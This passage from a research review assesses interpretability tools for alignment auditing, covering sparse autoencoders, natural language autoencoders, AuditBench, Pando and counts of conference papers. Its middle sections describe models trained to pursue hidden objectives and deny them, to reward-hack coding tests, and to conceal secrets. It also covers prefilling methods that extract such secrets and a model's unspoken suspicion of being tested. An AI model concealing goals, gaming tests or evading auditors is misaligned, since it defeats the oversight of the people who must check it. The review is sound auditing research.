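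Chanin also compared four variants of one SAE design, training each three times. Only 7 of 34 scores reliably distinguished the variants, and on several tests a different variant scored best in each set of runs. The most reliable test outside the basic reconstruction measures was a version of the 113-dataset probing study, but even it did not distinguish similar SAEs well.

AxBench gives some reason for caution about the comparisons. The SAEs' scores roughly tripled after researchers changed how they selected features and ran the tests, so the first result had partly measured bad selection. The benchmark made this mistake easy to find and correct, but it also drew people into improving steering scores, as the later papers show. Kantamneni and Engels say they would like to see SAEs trained directly for good performance on tasks, and note that the company Goodfire had already prioritized steering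 in its recent releases. This direction is risky for auditing, because the selection that improved steering in Wang and colleagues' experiment also removed the link between steering and interpretability.

### Known and unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, interpret the same results differently. In AxBench and the probing studies, researchers name a concept and use a method to detect it or add it to a text. SAEs have done better when researchers instead start with a question and don't know which concept will answer it.

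On this view, it was predictable that SAEs would do worse than simple methods. An SAE's reconstruction can't contain more information about a text than the original activation, and developers train models to follow prompts. The first explanation fits DeepMind's finding that probes did worse on reconstructions. It fits the probing study less well, because Kantamneni and colleagues knew that SAEs lose information but still expected them to have an advantage when training data was poor.

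Peng and colleagues' main example of success is a method for generating hypotheses, which Movva and others had developed. Given thousands of headlines and the number of clicks each received, it works as follows:

1. Train an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines.
2. Select the features that best predict clicks.
3. Have a language model describe what activates each one.

Each description becomes a hypothesis, such as "headlines that express surprise get more clicks". The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models or a prompted language model did, and human raters found them more helpful. Researchers can check a hypothesis by labelling the headlines directly, so an unreliable SAE feature causes fewer problems here than in a classifier.

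In another example, which is closer to auditing, researchers used SAEs to find which features of an answer predicted people's preferences in chatbot training data. They found that the preferred answers in some of the data were often toxic. Peng and colleagues also cite Anthropic's work on how a language model writes a rhyming couplet. After a first line ending in "grab it", a feature for "rabbit" was already active, and further interventions confirmed that the model had planned the rhyme.

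The two negative studies also contain discoveries. DeepMind's team noticed that one of the best SAE features for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. All the questions were in the harmless data, so a probe could have scored well by detecting question marks. The team corrected this problem before training the linear probe, so the SAE contributed to the linear probe's higher score. They weren't sure they would have noticed the problem using only linear probes.

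Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset of human and AI writing, where the AI texts more often ended with a full stop. They used another SAE feature to find sentences that a well-known grammar dataset had wrongly marked as correct. But they then found both problems with logistic regression, so the advantage of SAEs in discovery was smaller than it first appeared. In the first case, they ran the classifier over 2.8 million words and word fragments of ordinary text and looked at where it responded most strongly. They still found SAEs considerably easier to use, and they suspect that logistic regression would miss a flaw that was only the second or third strongest signal.

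A commenter on their *Takeaways* post argued that even an ideal SAE might lose the probing test, because a concept such as logical entailment could be a combination of many features, and the test let SAE probes use only a limited number, all from one layer. A respondent agreed that the results hardly matter to someone who wants SAEs only for discovery, but said it would be bad news for practical uses if SAEs capture the model's own concepts and not the ones people need.

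The distinction between known and unknown concepts explains the results fairly well, but the evidence for it is uneven. The negative results come from hundreds of tasks with carefully chosen competing methods, while the positive results come from a few applications. Movva, who led the work on hypotheses, is also one of the position paper's two lead authors. The paper's 2025 title included the words "Not to Act on Known Concepts". The 2026 version dropped them and acknowledges a growing number of good results on known concepts, including those of Arad and colleagues.

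Discovery tasks can also be scored. In the headline study, researchers knew they wanted to explain clicks, so they could count how many hypotheses held up. An auditor looking for a hidden fault may not know what outcome to explain, because there is no equivalent of click data to predict. Experiments with planted faults test more directly whether SAEs help in that situation.

### A benchmark for explanations

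Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a benchmark that scores explanations themselves. Its tasks include two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice science questions, and sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which a model should complete with "Mary". In one half of the benchmark, a method has to find the circuit that does the task. Researchers replace activations outside the proposed circuit $C$ with activations from a different input and measure how strongly the model still prefers the right answer. If $m$ is that preference, $N$ the whole model and $\varnothing$ the model with every component replaced, the circuit's faithfulness is

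$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

If the preference is 4 for the whole model, 0 for the empty circuit and 3 for the proposed one, the faithfulness is 0.75. A circuit that left out a component working against the right answer might reach 5, for a faithfulness of 1.25. Earlier papers disagreed about whether this was good, so MIB has two scores. With $C_k$ as the circuit that a method finds when it may use a fraction $k$ of the model's connections, they are

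$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

A higher CPR is better, and outperforming the model raises a circuit's score. CMD measures how much the circuit's behaviour differs from the model's, so 0 is best. CMD is more relevant to an auditor, because Mueller and colleagues recommend it for explaining everything a model does on a task, including unwanted behaviour.

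The other half of the benchmark tests whether a method can find where a model represents a given intermediate step of a computation. A method trained on examples of that step did best, and SAE features did no better than the model's neurons. This test doesn't measure useful work, so the result makes it harder to blame SAEs' poor record on capability-style scoring. But the researchers specify the intermediate step in advance, so the result is just as consistent with Peng and colleagues' view.

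A high score on MIB doesn't make a model better at arithmetic, because the model is unchanged. It also doesn't show that a method would uncover a hidden fault, because every task begins with a behaviour the researchers have already chosen. For example, a circuit for adding two numbers could be completely faithful in a model that also sabotages code.

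## Experiments that score tools by whether they uncover hidden behaviour

In an auditing game, experimenters train a hidden behaviour into a model and ask investigators to find it without telling them what to look for, whereas AxBench names the concept. The experimenters repeat the search with different tools and score each tool by its uplift, which is how much more often investigators succeed with the tool than without it. If investigators find the behaviour in 30% of attempts by chatting with the model, and in 45% when they also use an SAE, the SAE's uplift is 15 percentage points.

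Researchers call a model with a planted behaviour a "model organism", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study. They call a tool "white-box" if it needs the model's activations or weights, and "black-box" if it uses only inputs and outputs.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

Much of the later work builds on a game that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their target was a version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 with the hidden objective of pleasing reward models, which are the models that grade answers during training. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, explain how the experimenters planted it:

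1. They trained the model on text that included synthetic documents about an academic paper that doesn't exist, supposedly by a research group at Oxford. The invented paper listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, from a liking for chocolate in recipes to a dislike of advice to see a doctor.
2. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences when it answered users, and to conceal that it was doing so.

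An investigator who noticed chocolate in every recipe had found only a symptom. The hidden objective was the motive behind all the symptoms.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams of people searched for the model's hidden objective without knowing what it was, and three found it. SAEs were one of several techniques. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that the successful teams identified the objective by inspecting which features were active. Marks and colleagues also used black-box techniques, such as having the model write the user's next message, on the theory that it had learned to hide the objective only when speaking as the assistant.

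The apparent success of SAEs on the kind of unknown concept that Peng and colleagues had in mind depended in large part on access to the training data. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, explains that the successful interpretability tools in earlier games worked by helping the auditor trace the odd behaviour back to the data that caused it.

A follow-up by Bricken and colleagues, *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), supports this reading. They replaced the human teams with an AI agent. The agent could win with an SAE trained on the same data as the target model, but it failed when the SAE's training data left out the documents about the invented paper. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that an SAE trained on the target's data is essentially a complicated way of searching that data for incriminating passages. In a real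 audit, those passages might be very rare or absent.

Human games are also hard to repeat, because people who know the answer can't play again. Most later experiments therefore use AI investigators.

### Questioning the model and looking inside it

Outside auditors generally get only black-box access to new models, so it matters how much white-box access would add. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) tested this on three kinds of model that use knowledge they deny having. One gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it. Another follows an instruction encoded in Base64 but won't reveal it. The last gives advice suited to a woman (or, in another version, a man) but says it doesn't know the user's gender.

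The auditor was a smaller language model. In the baseline condition it saw only a prompt and the model's reply, and in the others it also got the output of a tool. One tool, the logit lens, converts a middle layer's activations into the words that the model would be likely to produce from them. Another was an SAE. Since many features are active at once, Cywiński and colleagues ranked each feature $f$ by

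$$\mathrm{score}(f) = \bar{a}_f \log\frac{1}{d_f},$$

where $\bar{a}_f$ is its average activation at selected words and $d_f$ is how often it is active in text generally. With natural logarithms, a feature that has an average activation of 2 and is active on 1% of text scores 9.2. One with an activation of 10 that is active on half of all text scores only 6.9. The auditor therefore sees features that are unusual for this conversation.

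On ordinary conversations, both the logit lens and the SAE improved the auditor's guesses in most settings. The same tools mostly did not help when applied to the model before it was trained on the secret, which is good evidence that they were detecting the planted knowledge.

When the auditor could question the model about its secret, a black-box technique called prefilling did better than white-box tools. The auditor writes the first words of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and the model continues. Prefilling, and a variant that has the model write the user's next message, succeeded more than 90% of the time with the coded instruction and the user's gender. White-box tools also beat the baseline on these two secrets, but by less. A model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, in which case the activations may not contain it. Almost nothing worked on the secret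 word until the researchers combined prefilling with a request for the word in another language.

AuditBench has more varied targets. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a secret loyalty to Russia's geopolitical interests, and a habit of giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which produced 56 models in total.

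The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. After a fixed amount of investigation it submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the behaviour. It made 16 attempts on each model with each tool.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and prefilling, user-message writing or plain text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same techniques, with a helper model that writes many varied prompts | 51.6–58.0% |
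| Chat and transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

White-box tools helped most on the easiest targets, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On these targets, the agent's average success rate rose from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9% with a white-box tool. On models with the stronger training against confession, white-box tools made the agent slightly worse on average. SAEs and the logit lens gave little benefit on any type of model.

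SAEs did help in individual cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when users discussed specific legislation. The agent found this in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting and in 8 of 16 with an SAE. The SAE showed features related to AI governance, which led the agent to ask about policy. With the helper-model version of prefilling, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts.

A tool can also reveal the right evidence without improving the agent's answers, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that fitted only the test cases. The SAE showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. Honesty steering hurt the agent's investigation, because steered models often admitted to faults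 they didn't have and the agent followed these false leads. Low uplift may therefore mean that the tool is poor or that the investigator used a good tool badly.

### Limiting what questions can reveal

Careless black-box questioning can also make white-box tools look better than they are. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed a game to prevent this. They trained 720 small models, each with its own hidden rule for answering yes or no to a question such as whether to buy a car. Every question lists ten attributes, and the rule depends on one to four of them. For example, a model might answer yes if the car is red and was built after 2015.

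The researchers trained a third of the models to explain their rules truthfully and a third to give confident explanations based on irrelevant attributes. The rest learned no explanation. The investigator saw a model's answers to ten random questions, plus the output of at most one tool, and had to predict the model's answers to other questions.

Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on what a tool can add. Let $D$ be the ten questions and answers, $V$ the model's explanation, $W$ the tool's output, and $Y$ the model's answer to a new question $X$. If $\mathrm{Acc}^{\star}$ is the best accuracy that any investigator could reach with the given information, then

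$$\mathrm{Acc}^{\star}(D,V,W) - \mathrm{Acc}^{\star}(D,V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y;W \mid D,V,X)}.$$

The term $I$ measures how much the tool's output reveals about the answer beyond what the investigator already knows. If $I$ is 0.005 nats, the tool can add at most 5 percentage points. If a model's explanation already reveals the whole rule, $I$ is zero, so even a perfect tool adds nothing.

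| Information besides the ten answers | No explanation | Truthful explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation, through prefilling | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| RelP (relevance patching) | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
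| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

RelP and the plain gradient method, which both estimate how strongly each attribute affects the answer, were the only white-box tools that reliably helped. Asking the model directly worked better when its explanations were truthful. Zhong and colleagues examined why the other tools failed. Whether an attribute belonged to the hidden rule accounted for 56% of the variation in RelP's attribute scores, compared with about 2% or less for SAE features and the logit lens. The logit lens mostly reflected which attributes the question mentioned, which the investigator could already see.

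On the models with misleading explanations, even RelP did only slightly better than a simple program with no access to the model's internals. The program scored 78.5% by searching for rules that fitted the ten answers. But it had to be given the form of the rules in advance, and an auditor of a real model wouldn't know that.

### Activations described in words

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) puts an activation into ordinary prose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, at Anthropic, train two copies of the target model together. One turns an activation $h$ into a description $z$, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained,

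$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{E\,\lVert h - \hat{h}(z)\rVert^2}{E\,\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2},$$

where $\hat{h}(z)$ is the rebuilt activation and $\bar{h}$ the average one. Always guessing the average gives 0 and perfect reconstruction gives 1. The finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Reconstruction had been a poor guide to how useful SAEs were, and the reconstruction score for NLAs doesn't directly reward true descriptions. The descriptions became more informative during training, but the rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly flat. So the researchers also tested NLAs on the model from Marks and colleagues' game.

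An agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated the model with different sets of tools, and to win it had to find the motive behind the model's habits. The NLA and the SAE had been trained on generic text that did not include the documents about the invented paper. Anthropic reports that agents with an NLA and no access to the model's training data won 12–15% of the time, while agents without an NLA won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then read NLA descriptions that identified this as a case of known reward model biases.

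This is the clearest white-box success without training data in these experiments, though the agents still failed more than four times in five. The result also depended on the set-up. NLAs trained on a later layer didn't mention reward models. When agents could search the documents from the first stage of training, they often searched for "reward model" and found the invented paper almost at once, and the NLA gave no benefit. The NLA's developers also changed the grading rules from Bricken and colleagues' study, which had given too little credit for evidence from inside the model. The change was reasonable, and they checked it against 22 reports they graded by hand, but it means they adjusted the score used to judge their own tool.

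The same team tested NLAs on faults that nobody had planted by using them on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA descriptions mentioned the other language long before the model wrote in it, as if the model had inferred that the user was not a native English speaker. This led the researchers to find faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer.

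In another case, testers rigged the model's calculator to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the calculator, and a separate method that traces the influence of SAE features supported this.

The researchers also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected a test without saying so. In a scenario where it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, it declined. Its written reasoning didn't mention a test, but an NLA description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". According to Anthropic, such signs appeared on 26% of problems in a standard coding benchmark and in less than 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share. Nobody can check directly what the model believed. But when the researchers rewrote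 test prompts to be more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same on all eleven tests, as expected if the NLA was detecting suspicion.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents the strongest challenge to these successes. All four researchers had helped develop activation oracles, language models that answer questions about another model's activations, and three had worked on NLAs, so they had little reason to want their own tools to fail.

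They collected odd behaviour from models' replies to real user prompts and found its causes by experiment. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 replies. The function's parameter names, "max" and "min", had misled the model: when an investigating agent changed them to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 replies.

Each experiment gave the researchers a question with a known answer, which was whether a particular edit to the prompt would substantially change the behaviour. They counted the answer as yes if the behaviour's frequency changed by at least 50 percentage points and as no if it changed by at most 15. A separate AI model then read the original conversation and estimated the probability of a yes, with or without a tool. The scores below are AUROCs over 1,294 questions about Gemma.

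| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |

No tool helped any predictor, and Gemini did much worse with the NLA. Changing the number of tool calls made no difference, nor did an overnight automated search for better prompts and settings.

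Karvonen and colleagues give a plausible reason why the tools do better on planted behaviour. Training on a narrow behaviour often leaves a concept active where it doesn't belong, so an auditor can look for concepts that appear in the activations but not in the conversation. A natural mistake usually comes from something in the conversation. The tools often showed both the cause and the behaviour but not the connection between them. Among 479 edits that changed the behaviour, the NLA's output included the causal link for only three.

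They also questioned whether the Opus 4.6 investigations had needed an NLA. They described four of the published cases, without their causes, to two older Claude models and asked for five possible explanations. For every case, both models named the published cause among their first three guesses in at least six of ten tries. The NLA may still have helped the researchers pick the right explanation, but a list of ordinary hypotheses would have included it.

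The predictor in this test only has to explain a behaviour that somebody has already noticed, whereas the investigator in an auditing game has to discover that there is something to explain. Karvonen and colleagues also barred the predictors from intervening on the model, because anyone who can edit the prompt can simply run the experiment. They regard the result mainly as a bad sign for harder cases where no such experiment is possible, such as determining whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested drove a model's behaviour.

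### How the planting affects the result

Even for a single planted behaviour, the outcome of a game depends on how the experimenters trained the model. In an early draft by Cywiński and colleagues, white-box tools did very well at finding the secret word, but the model had trained on little besides conversations about that word, which had biased its activations towards it. When they added ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data, the tools became less effective.

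Szablewski and colleagues trained small models to each have one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods for each quirk and adjusted the training so that the resulting models showed it about equally often. Otherwise, a tool might do better on one model only because the quirk was stronger in that model.

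The researchers then tried four white-box tools, including activation oracles and the logit lens. In most cases, the easiest and hardest versions of a quirk differed substantially in how hard they were to find. No ranking of the training methods held across all quirks, tools and models. However, quirks were often harder to find when the researchers mixed them into the model's ordinary training instead of adding them afterwards, and much harder still when the model had learned them by imitating another model's outputs. SAEs gave so little valid signal that the researchers left them out of the main results.

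These results suggest that the usual games make tools look better than they are, since a real fault would probably arise during ordinary training. But planting a behaviour carelessly can also make them look worse. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found in *How to Train Your Model Organism* that the models released with *Pando* had lost some of their ability to hold a conversation, and that their written reasoning was easy to distinguish from the original model's. They retrained 80 of the models with the same hidden rules, using a gentler method. The logit lens improved most on the models that had regained the most general ability, so its poor results in *Pando* may be partly due to damage to the models.

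Wang, Bau and Wallace suggest averaging the altered model's weights with the original's. If $W_0$ is the original weights, $W_1$ the altered weights and $q$ a number between 0 and 1, the new weights are $(1-q)W_0 + qW_1$. A smaller $q$ preserves more of the original model's abilities but weakens the planted behaviour. Averaging should make the targets more realistic, but it doesn't show whether a fault that arises naturally would look the same inside the model as a planted one.

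### Methods tested both ways

The choice of score would matter less if methods with high task scores also did well at auditing, but only a few methods can be compared on both. Prompting beat SAEs by a wide margin in AxBench, and black-box techniques beat them in most of the auditing experiments, so both kinds of test give the same order. But the AxBench prompt told the model to mention a concept, whereas an auditor uses prompts to get a model to reveal something it is hiding.

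Steering is harder to assess because its value to an auditor depends on the direction. On AuditBench's easiest targets, steering with a direction based on confessions was among the best white-box tools, while steering towards honesty made the agent perform worse overall. A single score for steering would hide this difference. Gradient methods, which helped in *Pando*, belong to the same broad family as saliency maps, but the segmentation studies tested saliency maps on images and on different models.

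None of these games included ConceptAttention, ROME or AlphaEdit, three of the clearest examples of methods with high task scores. So few methods have been tested both ways that nobody can say whether task scores generally predict success at auditing. SAEs have had successes at auditing, but mostly when related training data was available or when a black-box technique could do at least as well. This evidence rules out the explanation that SAEs scored poorly on tasks simply because the tasks were the wrong kind of test.

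### Auditing scores as targets

An auditing game is also a benchmark, and people can learn to win it without becoming better auditors. AuditBench accepts ten guesses and has 14 published behaviours, so an investigator that had memorised the list and named ten at random would succeed 71% of the time without examining the model. The best tool succeeded 58% of the time. Memorisation is unlikely to have affected the AuditBench results, because the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, was already available when the benchmark was built, but later models may have been trained on the list. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose Sonnet 4.6 as their investigator because it had no knowledge of Marks and colleagues' game.

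Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 of the 56 models, so some of the tools' advantage could come from tuning. All 12 had the weaker training against confession, and white-box tools later helped only on models with that training. The model on which the SAE found opposition to AI regulation was also one of the 12. The tools may also have worked on the models with weaker training because those models are easier, as the black-box results suggest.

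Zhong and colleagues have already used *Pando* for automated optimisation, with an AI agent that ran 78 experiments over about 25 hours to look for a better investigator. The agent gained one or two points of accuracy over RelP, mostly within the margin of error, and found no new source of information about the models. The gain carried over to other decisions and to models with misleading explanations, which is reassuring, but all the models followed the same simple kind of rule.

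A greater risk is that tools will succeed by looking for concepts that don't belong in the conversation. This trick wins games with narrowly trained models, so competition on those games would reward tools that do it well, but Karvonen and colleagues' results suggest that such tools may not help with faults that arise naturally. Designers can make the trick harder to use by planting behaviours that tool developers haven't seen, using several training methods, and by including models with nothing planted. An investigator that always reports a hidden motive would then lose points for false alarms, which AuditBench's success rate doesn't count.

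## What gets published at the main conferences

Experiments with planted behaviours seldom appear at the main machine learning conferences. A project released in July 2026 classified all 55,794 papers accepted by ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS since 2019, and counted 2,328 (4.2%) on AI safety. Interpretability was the largest safety topic, with 657 papers, while only five papers were mainly about model organisms.

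### How a language model sorted the papers

The project used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to sort each paper by its title and abstract into one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. The project then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 topics.

| Topic | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28.2% |
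| Alignment training | 457 | 19.6% |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 12.8% |
| Red-teaming (looking for inputs that make a model misbehave) | 286 | 12.3% |
| Safeguards | 199 | 8.5% |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 7.0% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | 2.4% |
| Monitoring | 53 | 2.3% |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 1.5% |
| Control (limiting the harm an untrustworthy model can do) | 9 | 0.4% |
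| Model organisms | 5 | 0.2% |
| Six other topics | 111 | 4.8% |

Interpretability has six and a half times as many papers as monitoring, deception, control and model organisms combined. The topics don't separate auditing from other work, so this ratio doesn't show whether the field neglects auditing. A paper on using probes to catch a lying model could fall under interpretability, monitoring or deception, but it counts only once. Red-teaming is also a search for faults, though it usually relies on the model's outputs.

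The smallest totals are the least certain. The project published its rubric and the model's reasoning for each paper, but its summary gives no error rate for the topics. If the model put 1% of the safety papers under the wrong topic, 23 papers would be misplaced, more than the 14 on control and model organisms combined.

| Year | Safety papers | Percentage of all accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% |
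| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 8.3% |

About 91% of the safety papers date from 2024 or later, so the totals by topic mostly describe recent research. Adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 until interpretability overtook it in 2023. Monitoring, deception and dangerous-capability evaluations have grown from almost nothing. They might have grown faster if fewer people had chosen interpretability, but its growth has not kept them out of the conferences.

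Most of the growth came from people outside specialist safety organisations. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a safety organisation or funder that the project tracked. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose full text the project could retrieve (16%) had such a link. Researchers without this backing may depend more on what conferences reward, which would make the argument about incentives more relevant to them, but the project didn't compare how the two groups evaluate their methods.

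The training programme MATS led 48 of the safety papers, more than any other organisation. It deliberately reduced the share of interpretability research in its early 2025 cohort and increased its work on evaluations, oversight and control.

### What the counts leave out

Accepted papers alone can't show whether reviewers favour a topic. These conferences generally accept 20% to 30% of submissions. If they accepted 25% on every topic, the 657 interpretability papers would come from about 2,600 submissions and the nine control papers from 36, and the whole difference would be due to what people submitted. A test for reviewer bias would have to compare accepted and rejected papers on the same topic.

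The safety class also excludes a lot of research on explanations. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, found 617 papers on explaining models at six meetings of the same three conferences. For 2023 and 2024, the July classification has only 471 safety papers on all topics. The 617 papers cover a slightly different period, with ICLR 2025 instead of ICLR 2023, but most of them probably belong to the class that contains explainable AI. Papers that test saliency maps by segmentation could easily be in that class too.

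Much of the auditing work is missing because researchers publish it elsewhere. Google DeepMind published its study of probes for harmful intent as a blog post, and Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of tests appeared in the system card, a document released with the model. The page *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)* in Shallow Review, a directory of safety research, lists 33 papers on reverse-engineering models, 9 on extracting knowledge that a model may not express, and 11 on detecting lies and deception. The first group is less than twice the size of the other two combined. These lists are short and use different categories from the July classification, so the comparison is only weak evidence that conference papers understate the share of work on detection.

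Broader counts of safety research depend even more on definitions. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) used groups of papers linked by citations. They found eight groups with a large share of safety research, containing 15,197 papers: 6,154 in three groups on robustness, 5,004 in two on interpretability, and 4,039 in three on learning goals from people. The eight groups together made up less than 1% of AI research.

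Toner and Acharya had trouble separating interpretability from work on performance. They left out a group of papers on language processing because some studied how models represent language while others clearly aimed to improve results. They also left out research on "disentanglement", which can make a model's internal representations easier to interpret but often has other aims. They hypothesized, without testing it, that the prestige of adversarial examples (inputs designed to fool a model) might have led researchers to neglect other robustness problems. This resembles the worry about task scores in interpretability.

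CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) uses a much wider definition of safety and applies it to academic articles with a trained classifier. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* puts the total at about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023, or 2% of AI research, with growth of 312% over the period. An earlier ETO analysis, *The state of global AI safety research*, listed algorithmic fairness, gender bias and explainable machine learning among the notable themes. In ETO's figures for 2019 to 2024, 11,829 articles had an American author, 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 articles overall. These counts don't show how anyone judged interpretability methods.

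### How papers test their explanations

No published study appears to have sorted interpretability papers by whether they report a task score or an auditing result. The closest is by Moshkovitz and colleagues, who used the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of the 617 papers in their sample. The answers record what the papers claim, not whether the claims are sound.

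One question was whether a paper claimed to demonstrate a concrete downstream impact in its experiments, and about 76% did. The question's examples were debugging models, improving their performance and identifying spurious correlations, so a paper that raised a classifier's accuracy and a paper that revealed a classifier's reliance on a hospital tag would both count.

| Share of papers that claim to | NeurIPS 2023 | NeurIPS 2024 | ICML 2023 | ICML 2024 | ICLR 2024 | ICLR 2025 |
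|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrate a downstream impact | 75% | 71% | 84% | 70% | 79% | 78% |
| Test faithfulness | 49% | 52% | 58% | 53% | 63% | 61% |
| Offer a new method as the main contribution | 75% | 80% | 76% | 75% | 75% | 80% |
| Include a user study | 11% | 11% | 11% | 9% | 11% | 11% |
| Be mainly about mechanistic interpretability | 18% | 23% | 8% | 17% | 20% | 30% |

The first row should have risen if the conferences were putting more weight on practical results, but it fell slightly at NeurIPS and ICLR and sharply at ICML. However, one year is a short time, and the percentages for ICML 2023 imply a sample of only 38 papers. The most consistent change was the growth of mechanistic interpretability. The large share of new methods fits the complaint by Orgad and colleagues that novelty is enough for acceptance. It fits about equally well with the idea that reviewers reward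 task scores, since a new method usually comes with a score.

The researchers checked 25 of the language model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. With a sample that small, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 96%, so differences of a few points in the table mean little.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) classified 276 interpretability papers by how they used a model's written reasoning. Of these, 20 treated it as the explanation itself, and 81 made it one part of their method. In *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024), Calderon and Reichart followed trends in methods across thousands of papers and found that researchers who don't develop language models are less interested in models' internal components than those who do.

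The missing study would be fairly easy to do. Someone could read a random 200 of the 657 interpretability papers and record whether each one's main experiment measures performance on a useful task, tests faithfulness, or looks for a fault that investigators had not been told about. That sample would estimate each share to within about six percentage points. Reading only the abstracts would not be enough, because an abstract may mention safety when the experiments have nothing to do with it.

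### Two reviews of evaluation practice

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, by Nauta and colleagues, is a manual review of 312 papers that introduced a method. The papers came from twelve conferences between 2014 and 2020 and had titles about explanation or interpretation. Of these, 58% evaluated their explanations quantitatively and 22% ran a user study. Only 23% of the user studies involved experts in the relevant field, or about 5% of all the papers.

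Nauta and colleagues distinguish coherence, an explanation's agreement with existing knowledge and beliefs, from correctness, their term for faithfulness. Many of the quantitative papers measured only one property of an explanation, most often coherence, and fewer papers measured correctness. By these definitions, a segmentation score measures coherence because it compares a map with an outline that a person drew.

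We can't use the review to determine whether task scores are more common than auditing, because Nauta and colleagues excluded much of both. They left out measures of the underlying model's performance, such as accuracy, and cases in which researchers used explanations to investigate a model, for instance to check it for bias. They excluded these investigations because they use explanations rather than evaluate them. That is sensible for a review of evaluation methods, but auditors want explanations for purposes such as finding bias.

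Suh and colleagues' figure of 0.7% for tests with people is far below the 22% in Nauta's review and the 11% that Moshkovitz and colleagues found. Most of the gap is probably because Suh and colleagues searched only titles and abstracts, across many fields, whereas Nauta and colleagues read the main text of each paper. For the main machine learning conferences, a figure between 10% and 20% is more plausible than one below 1%.

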